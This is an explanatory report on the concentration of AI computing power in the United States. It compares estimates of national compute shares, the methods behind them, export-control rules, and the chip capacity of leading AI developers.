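# The concentration of AI computing power in the United States and its effects on safety research and model development

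## What compute is and how it reaches the people who use it

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in large data centres. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Five American companies own roughly 70 per cent of the world's stock. Many of these numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, because chip makers and AI companies seldom disclose exact counts.

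Training a leading model requires a great many of these chips. Testing such a model, studying how it works inside, and stopping people from misusing it also require them, in varying amounts.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

Nearly all the work of an AI model consists of simple multiplications and additions, and an AI chip performs enormous numbers of them at the same time. The American company Nvidia sells the most common AI chips, graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and one AI chip running at full power needs roughly 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

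A leading model is far too large for one chip, so engineers wire chips together into clusters, where thousands can work on one job. Clusters are built from racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers release the heat outdoors. Analysts can find a site by spotting its chillers in satellite images, then estimate from the cooling equipment how much compute it holds.

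### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A cluster of chips runs the model on a batch of text, measures how far off its predictions were, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's question. The chips produce the answer one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that is often part of a word. A single answer takes very little compute, but the total grows as more people use the model and as answers get longer.

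The size of a training run is measured in operations (single multiplications or additions), and the speed of a chip in operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations on a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. At 8-bit precision, a number format explained below, an H100 can perform at most about 2,000 trillion operations per second, so the cluster's top speed was about 200 million trillion operations per second. At that speed, the training would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, compared with about 400,000 years on a 2024 iPad Pro. The actual run must have taken longer than 29 days, because no cluster sustains its top speed.

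### Converting a mixed fleet

Large companies own chips of several makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts usually convert the total to H100 equivalents (H100e) instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. "8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits, a coarse format that developers now use widely for both training and inference. "Dense" excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and would inflate the figure. Where a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

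Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s into 46,554 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 0.315 H100e each.

| Chip | Number of chips | Speed relative to an H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 200,000 | 0.315 | 63,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 |
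| Google TPUv7 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| Whole fleet | 450,000 | | 443,000 |

The TPUs make up less than a quarter of the chips but supply more than half of the compute. By the same calculation, one million TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

The H100 is becoming outdated as a unit of measurement. By January 2026 it accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 accounted for most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Some estimates therefore use B300 equivalents (B300e), which are calculated the same way but divide by the B300's speed. The B300 is more than twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so any fleet comes to less than half as many B300e as H100e. Readers comparing two estimates have to check which unit each one uses.

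Electrical power is the third common measure, and for data centres still under construction it is often the only one available. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the average consumption of Seattle. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) gives all three measures for a data centre in Indonesia: about 84,000 H100e, a top speed of 167 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 72 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. That is about 860 watts per H100e, so a gigawatt of such equipment would provide nearly 1.2 million H100e. This ratio changes quickly, since leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. It also depends on what the power figure includes. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the power of the computing equipment, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the whole site draws roughly twice the combined rating of the chips alone.

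### What peak speed leaves out

Two chips with the same H100e value can perform quite differently in practice. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory (MUFG, *The AI Weekly*, 2026) compared with the H100's 80. The difference matters most for inference, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates tokens, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore considers its H100e conversion most accurate for training. In November 2026 it introduced a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and the communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

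The count also leaves out networking. A training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. Epoch AI notes that some owners build clusters without the connections that the most demanding AI work requires. Those chips are still counted in full, even though nobody could train a leading model on them efficiently.

A fleet's size in H100e also does not measure how heavily it is used. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep the average power draw of large AI data centres between 60 and 80 per cent of capacity. Even a chip drawing power may be waiting for data. Estimates based on sales include chips that have left the factory but will not run for weeks or months.

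The choice of number format can also affect the comparison. Epoch AI argues that it rarely does, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of every chip alike. It does matter when only some of the chips support the shorter format. The American think tank IFP estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips produced in 2026 if no AI chips crossed the border, legally or otherwise. The lower figure uses the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the higher figure uses their 4-bit speed. H100e is good enough for rough comparisons of scale, but a difference of 20 or 30 per cent between two fleets of different chips means little.

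### From the designer to the developer

Nvidia designs the chips used at Stargate Abilene, a data centre complex in Texas. TSMC, a company in Taiwan that fabricates nearly all the world's leading AI chips, manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joins it to the processor. An assembler then builds the finished chips into servers.

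At Abilene, the buyer is Oracle, a cloud company that rents out computing capacity. State of AI's *Compute Index* reports that Oracle owns the chips, Crusoe constructs the buildings and acts as landlord, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents the capacity and runs its models there. It also reports that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to the site between June and August 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute through cloud companies. Conversely, Epoch AI notes that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use much of the compute Google owns, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

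### Hosted, owned and used

The Abilene site is in Texas, and every company that handles its chips once they arrive is American, so its compute counts as American whether one goes by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. In the Malaysian state of Johor, these methods can give different answers. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, write that Oracle's business with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, turned Johor into the second-largest AI hub in the world. When Oracle owns chips there and ByteDance rents them, the compute counts toward Malaysia's share of hosted compute, the United States' share of owned compute and China's share of used compute.

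Shares of compute by location, ownership and use can differ even when the owner is not American. The news site The Decoder reported that Aolani Cloud, a company with investors from Singapore and a holding company in the Cayman Islands, has rented H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned expansion to 500 NVL72 racks, worth around $2.5 billion. In *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), Epoch AI could not identify the owner of the chips at a Johor site of about 584,000 H100e, seven times the size of Oracle's in Batam.

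American export law is one reason why Chinese firms rent computing power. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company has required an American licence since 2023, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. Renting was treated differently, and Nvidia maintained that the rules allowed cloud companies outside China to rent computing power to Chinese firms "by design".

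A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap, and it uses all three ways of assigning compute, by location, ownership and use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. But exporters need a licence anywhere in the world if the chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so some 750 of them reach the limit. Oracle could therefore still ship chips to its own site in Johor without a licence for Malaysia, but it would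 need one to serve ByteDance on any large scale. The law firm also says the rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal.

Governments can also use ownership to influence computing beyond their borders, because a state has authority over its own companies abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, or 48 per cent by investment value. The share by value is the better guide to compute, but it is rough because investment is only a proxy for chips and the researchers could not identify the operators of projects with 36 per cent of the value.

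The share of compute a developer uses is the hardest to determine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their customers access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic and split the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether the chips running such a service count as the developer's.

### Safety research, evaluations and safeguards

AI safety work draws on the same supply of chips. Safety research aims at general knowledge of how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to understand them, and how to detect or limit the harm they can do. In one common kind of study, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads millions of passages, then train a second, smaller network to sort that activity into recognisable concepts. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch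 Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a score that combines the results of nearly 40 sets of test problems, and someone has to run the model on the problems to get each result. A safeguard is a measure that a company applies to a particular model or service to prevent harm. A misuse classifier, for example, is a second model that reads users' requests and the answers to them, and blocks those that would help someone build a weapon. It uses chips for as long as the service runs.

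At the leading AI companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down, compute took between 54 and 62 per cent of the total. The heads of most major AI companies have said they want more chips than they can buy, so a safety researcher who needs a thousand H100s for a week competes for them with colleagues training the next model and customers paying to use the current one.

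## Estimates of the US share and why they differ

Most estimates place between two thirds and three quarters of the world's AI compute in the United States. Estimates of China's share vary much more, from just over 5 per cent to 15 per cent, depending on the analyst and what they count. Nobody keeps a complete register of AI chips, so analysts rely on indirect evidence such as press releases, company accounts, customs declarations and power connections. Each of these sources misses different chips.

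### Counting known supercomputers

The most direct method is to list every large AI system that anyone has reported and add up the speeds. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) did this for 2019 to early 2025 in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web and existing lists of supercomputers and recorded about 500 systems. They included systems that were on a single campus, used chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer when they began operating. For each system, they looked up the number and type of chips, multiplied the number by the chip's advertised speed, and assigned the result to the country where the system was located.

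At the start of 2019 the United States had about 70 per cent of the recorded total and China about 20 per cent. By March 2025 the shares were about 75 and 15 per cent, and Epoch AI gave the same figures for May 2025.

The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and few of Google's TPUs, because Google says little about where it installs them. Governments usually publish details of their machines, so public systems are probably over-represented.

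A sample of that size is more of a problem because a few very large systems dominate the total. Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and supplied more than a fifth of the recorded American total. Without it, the American share drops from 75 to 70 per cent. Adding one unreported Chinese system of the same size would instead lower the American share to 64 per cent and raise China's to 28.

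This fragility probably explains why China's recorded share doubled to about 40 per cent by the start of 2022 and then fell back. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the share really changed that way or whether their low coverage produced the pattern. One doubtful entry is Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine with more than 100,000 processors that ranked among the ten fastest AI systems of its time. Its processors mainly do the work of ordinary central processors, and the researchers were unsure whether to count them as AI chips but decided to include them.

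Researchers disagree somewhat about which way the Chinese figure errs. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat it as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Pilz and colleagues accept that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but they found no effect on their coverage, and they consider the country shares fairly robust because they could check them against other data. American companies also hide a great deal, so the census would understate China's share only if it missed a larger fraction of Chinese capacity than of American capacity. The sales data discussed below suggest the opposite.

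The estimated US share also depends on the unit used. The shares of 75 and 15 per cent are based on 16-bit speed and give a ratio of 5 to 1. In H100 equivalents, which are based on 8-bit speed, the same American systems total 850,000 and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. The paper's text says "almost 9 times", slightly more than its rounded totals give. The ratio is probably higher in H100 equivalents because more of the chips in the recorded Chinese systems lacked 8-bit arithmetic, and so gained no speed from the shorter format.

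The 75 per cent figure covers only systems already in operation. Epoch AI's version of the dataset also lists planned systems, for which the numbers are much less reliable. The data centre company Sesterce, for example, announced 500,000 GPUs at two French sites with a combined 600 megawatts. The chip count did not match the power, so the person compiling the entries relied on the power and entered 150,000 chips for each site. A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100e, more than twenty times the recorded American total of March 2025, with a note that this is a very rough estimate from the stated power and completion year. Any chart of national shares in 2030 drawn from the dataset would consist largely of such guesses, and the Federal Reserve staff left China out of theirs because they had too little information about its plans.

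Finally, the census is old for this industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace has continued, the compute running in March 2025 is about an eighth of what exists in December 2026, and the census doesn't show where the rest is located.

### Tracing sales to owners

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many chips five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have delivered, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. These designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, so this method covers far more of the total than the census does.

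Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers is the hard part because Nvidia does not publish a customer list. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of how much of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from each hyperscaler. It compares these estimates with the hyperscalers' capital spending and adjusts any that look wrong, which led it to raise Meta's share for the latest year. It then allocates the chips in proportion to revenue, but gives hyperscalers slightly more because they pay less per chip than the average customer. To express the uncertainty, it repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

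By this count, at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share had been falling. The five American hyperscalers owned more than 70 per cent. There is no single figure for the United States, but its share is higher than that of the hyperscalers, because other American companies such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave also own chips, and lower than the total for all owners outside China, which is about 95 per cent. The American share includes chips that American companies keep abroad, in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere.

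The Chinese figure for legal sales is more reliable than one might expect, because Nvidia designed special versions of its chips for the Chinese market after the export controls of October 2022. A sale of one of these models is good evidence that the chip went to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the country's chips by type. Its least certain figures are for Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250X, which were sold worldwide, so analysts have to estimate what fraction reached China.

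Some omissions make China's share look smaller than it is. Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer in the count. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so older chips are missing, although growth has been so fast that these cannot matter much. Measuring chips by their rated speed may make China's share look larger than it is. By that measure, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but its chips may fall short of their ratings in practice.

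### Adding smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest known omission from the sales count. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

Epoch AI estimated this range in two ways. Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain and then sell them in China, so one can estimate the traffic at either point. For the supply side, Epoch AI built a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated claims and up for cases that reporters and investigators had missed. For the resale side, it looked at how many vendors and brokers were active in China and how many chips they handled. The two resulting ranges overlap substantially, but this is only partly reassuring because some of the sources describe both the diversion and the resale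 of the same chips. The correction for undetected cases is also a judgement that nobody can check directly.

These numbers can be used to correct the 5 per cent figure for smuggling. Google's stock of around 5 million H100e is roughly a quarter of the world total in Epoch AI's count, so the total is about 20 million and China's legal share is about 1 million. The count already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, but credits them to other owners, so moving them to China does not change the world total. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips gives China 1.66 million H100e, or about 8 per cent. The low estimate gives a share between 6 and 7 per cent, and the high estimate gives 13 per cent.

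Epoch AI also describes its median smuggling estimate as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies that China has about 2 million H100e, or 10 per cent of the world total. The difference between 8 and 10 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling. Even on the high estimate, China has less compute than Google alone.

Renting is harder to correct for because a count of owners doesn't include renters. Estimates of Chinese use have to rely on other evidence.

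### Following chips across borders

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production, and it measures compute by where it is hosted. China has about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself, and all other countries together have about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the supercomputer census.

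An advantage of customs data is that traders in most countries must file them, whereas a company can choose not to announce a cluster. But a customs form gives a shipment's value and a broad category of goods, so analysts must infer which chips are inside. A server that clears customs in one country may also be shipped on to another.

Two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An analyst who used only Malaysia's export records would count most of those servers in Malaysia, while one who used China's import records would count them in China. The choice makes no difference to the US share, but it matters for China's, which is a tenth of the world's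 compute or less.

The 72 per cent is also cumulative, covering everything since 2022, so it differs slightly from the share of what is running today, though recent shipments dominate both. Of the methods discussed here, this is probably the best guide to the hosted share, because it covers far more of the stock than the census and, unlike the sales count, tracks location rather than ownership. It would be more convincing if a second organisation had reproduced it. Epoch AI also produced the sales count and the smuggling estimate, and helped produce the census, so an error in its assumptions about chips could affect several of these numbers.

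### Measuring power

One estimate comes from research on AI's greenhouse gas emissions. These depend on how each site gets its electricity, so Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, had to find the sites and estimate the power of each.

The researchers assembled an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds from operators' websites, government and utility records, and other public sources. Few operators disclose whether a data centre runs AI, but the researchers found specific evidence of AI chips, AI work or purpose-built AI facilities at 181 sites. They trained a statistical model to identify the features that distinguish these sites from the rest, such as high power, densely packed racks and liquid cooling, and turned the result into threshold rules that they could apply to the whole inventory.

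Sites near the boundary count in part. The researchers repeated the classification 5,000 times with small disturbances and weighted each site by the share of runs in which it came out as an AI site. A borderline site that did so in 3,000 runs would count for 60 per cent of its power.

They used reported power where they could find it. Elsewhere they estimated it from the number of racks, the floor area or, failing those, the number of chips. For instance, a hall with 1,000 racks drawing 100 kilowatts each would have a computing load of 100 megawatts.

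For 2024 they identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 per cent, was in the United States. Texas had 1.9 gigawatts, Virginia 1.8 and Tennessee 1.1. They also added up announced expansion plans for 2030, which came to 48.5 gigawatts worldwide and 35.3 gigawatts, or 73 per cent, in the United States. China is second in that projection with 2.5 gigawatts, about 5 per cent, and the United Kingdom is third with 1.4.

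Power is an imperfect proxy for compute. Chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, so a site whose chips are two years newer does almost twice as much computing with the same electricity. A country that has bought most of its chips recently, or can buy the most efficient ones, therefore has a larger share of the world's compute than of the world's AI power. This is truer of the United States than of China, so 67 per cent probably underestimates the US share of compute in 2024.

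Missing evidence has the opposite effect. Xie and colleagues leave a data centre without public signs of AI unresolved, and count it towards the total only if its physical features match the rules. Countries whose operators publish less will therefore look smaller than they are, perhaps seriously so for China. China's projected share for 2030 is 5 per cent, half what customs records show since 2022. China may be falling that far behind, but its operators may also be announcing fewer of their plans where the researchers could find them.

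The researchers estimate that AI used 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2024. This narrow range accounts for uncertainty about power, efficiency and how heavily sites run, but not for the possibility that the rules select the wrong buildings. The weights also do not show how much of a mixed site's electricity goes to AI.

The projection for 2030 depends on a few very large American projects. The four biggest campuses, two in Texas and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania, have a combined expected load of 10.1 gigawatts. If those four were not built and everything else went ahead, the American share would be about 66 per cent instead of 73, almost the same as in 2024.

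### Turning a ratio into a share

Policy debates usually concern only the United States and China, and many analysts give a ratio between the two. Pilz and Khan (2026), in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, use data on chip shipments and their destinations to project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China by location, and 8.1 times as much by user.

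The gap between the two ratios roughly indicates how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If American users have exactly as much compute as is located in the United States, Chinese users must have 36 per cent more than is located in China, because 11 divided by 8.1 is 1.36. This assumption is crude because American developers also use foreign data centres. If they use many, the true figure for Chinese renting would be higher. Still, the comparison shows that counting compute by user instead of by location changes the estimate about as much as the choice of method does. If the American licensing rule of November 2026 cuts off large rentals as intended, the user ratio should move towards the location ratio.

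Pilz and Khan also compare the top five developers in each country. They project a ratio of 10 to 1, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls between 6 and 18. Measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory, the ratio is 6.2 to 1. The American lead may therefore be much smaller for inference than in raw arithmetic. Export controls help explain the difference. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, is much slower at arithmetic than an H100 but has faster memory.

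A ratio of 11 to 1 does not mean that the United States has eleven twelfths of the world's compute. It has eleven twelfths of what the two countries hold between them, and the share of every other country has to come off first. If the rest of the world holds a fraction *w* of the total and the ratio is *r* to 1, the American share is

(1 − *w*) × *r* / (*r* + 1).

If the rest of the world has 15 per cent of AI computing power, the United States and China share the remaining 85 per cent. At a ratio of 11 to 1, the American share is 0.85 × 11/12, or 78 per cent, and China's is 7 per cent. The 15 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

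| Share held by the rest of the world | US share at 5 to 1 | US share at 7 to 1 | US share at 11 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| 15% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 77.9% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

If the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 11:1, each additional percentage point in the rest of the world's share lowers the American share by 0.9 points. Raising the ratio has a diminishing effect because China's share is already small. With the rest of the world at 15 per cent, an increase from 11:1 to 18:1 would add less than 3 points to the American share.

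Very different estimates of China's share can produce the same figure for the United States. The 2025 census has a US-to-China ratio of 5 to 1 and a rest-of-world share of 10 per cent, which puts the US share at 75 per cent. The 2026 projection by location has a ratio of 11 to 1, which also gives 75 per cent if the rest of the world holds 18 per cent, as in the customs data. The US share looks stable between the two, while China's falls from 15 per cent to 7. The ratio is the relevant figure for comparing the two countries, but estimating what is available to researchers in, say, France or India requires the rest-of-world share, which few of the estimates were designed to measure.

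Other published ratios fall within this range. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the customs shares of 72 and 10 per cent imply about the same ratio. A ratio alone does not show whether it compares computing power by location, ownership or use.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed an American share of 87 per cent for 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a figure of 80 per cent by 2028. Neither of these well-known figures is a count, and both carry less weight than an estimate that others can retrace, but they can be checked against the evidence. If the United States has 11 times as much computing power as China, an American share of 87 per cent would leave China with 8 per cent and all other countries with 5,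 far below the 18 per cent in the customs data. The 87 per cent therefore looks too high as the share located in the United States, but it is possible as the share owned by American companies, which own much of the capacity in other countries. At the same ratio, Bessent's 80 per cent would leave about 13 per cent for countries other than the United States and China, which is within the range of the counts.

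### Rankings and totals that measure something else

The Top500, a long-running list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI compute. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, so the list omits even very large clusters if the companies that own them don't take part. The ranking also measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, a precise format that scientists need for simulations. AI developers use 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and a machine can be fast in these but slow in 64-bit, or the reverse.

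The Top500 list developed around government-funded machines for science, but companies have since built more powerful ones. In March 2025, the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the 16-bit speed of Colossus. Pilz and colleagues used the Top500 to find systems with many GPUs, which is one reason their own census probably covers public machines better than private ones.

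Counting data centres is similarly misleading. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. But most of the world's data centres were not built for AI, and they differ enormously in size. In Xie and colleagues' inventory, the 391 AI-oriented sites expected by 2030 make up 4 per cent of all facilities but 29 per cent of the power.

Production figures give by far the largest gap between the two countries. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that American production in 2026 will be about 6.89 million B300e, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. "American" must refer to the companies that design the chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. More importantly, the estimate covers only one year's output, while China's stock also includes Nvidia chips bought, legally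 or otherwise, over many years. The production ratio therefore shows where China would be heading if it had to rely on Huawei alone, and does not measure what the two countries can use today.

### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Date | Quantity measured | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 75%, China 15% (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 16-bit speed of known AI supercomputers, by location | Covers 10–20% of capacity; one large system can shift the shares |
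| China just over 5%, five US hyperscalers over 70% (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Computing power of chips sold, by owner | Omits smuggled chips and Chinese rentals abroad, so China looks small |
| US 72%, China about 10% (Epoch AI) | 2022 to October 2026 | Compute by country where chips ended up | Misdeclared and re-exported goods; chip types inferred from trade data |
| US 67% (Xie and colleagues) | 2024 | Power capacity of AI-oriented sites, by location | Ignores chip efficiency, which lowers the US share; misses undisclosed sites |
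| US 73%, China 5% (Xie and colleagues) | 2030 projection | Existing and announced power capacity, by location | Depends on public plans and a few huge US projects |
| US to China 11 to 1 (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 projection | Compute by location | Says nothing about other countries; leaves out Chinese rentals abroad |
| US to China 8.1 to 1 (Pilz and Khan) | End of 2026 projection | Compute by user | Rental contracts are hard to observe |
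| US to Huawei 43–111 to 1 (IFP, cited by Feith) | 2026 | One year's chip production | Excludes existing stock and imports, so China looks very small |

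## Which companies hold the capacity and why it is in the United States

Most of the American share belongs to five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million.

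Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats the technology company that controls a data centre as its owner, even if outside investors hold part of it or the company has pledged it as security for a loan. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its figures because they rent nearly all their computing power.

The hyperscalers rent chips out, assign them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run older products. The recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram are now large neural networks of the same general type as a chatbot, and they may use about half of Meta's AI compute. Epoch AI does not know which of the three uses takes the most compute across the five companies.

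Private ownership on this scale is recent. In the supercomputer census by Pilz and colleagues, companies owned less than 40 per cent of the recorded performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15. The rest had mixed owners, or was private but received more than a quarter of its funding from a government. According to Epoch AI, public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold, which over six years amounts to 34-fold and almost 390-fold growth. The true shift was probably larger, because the census is biased towards public machines.

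### How much the leading developers use

Ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a particular laboratory can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five frontier developers, counting research, training and inference together. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
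|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI bases its OpenAI figure on the power capacity of the company's data centres, which OpenAI has disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a lag for installation, and estimates how many of them the added power could run. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI had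 both generations, and its average was roughly 900 H100e per megawatt.

Epoch AI also estimates capacity from spending, dividing a developer's annual rate of spending on cloud compute by the cost of renting one H100e for a year. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 an hour, an H100e costs about $17,000 a year, which gives Anthropic roughly 209,000 H100e. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. OpenAI's two estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

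Anthropic's figure for 2025 is based on weaker evidence, a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts taken from an investor memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. That would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, provides some physical evidence for a large total. It had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and Anthropic rents many more elsewhere.

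For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main difficulty is estimating each laboratory's share of its parent company's chips. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69 per cent was installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent overall, which gives about 1.58 million H100e (4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46). The split at Meta between the laboratory and the recommender systems is even less certain, and Epoch AI describes its own estimate as "vibe-sy". Given this uncertainty, OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind in the table means very little. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres in the Memphis area.

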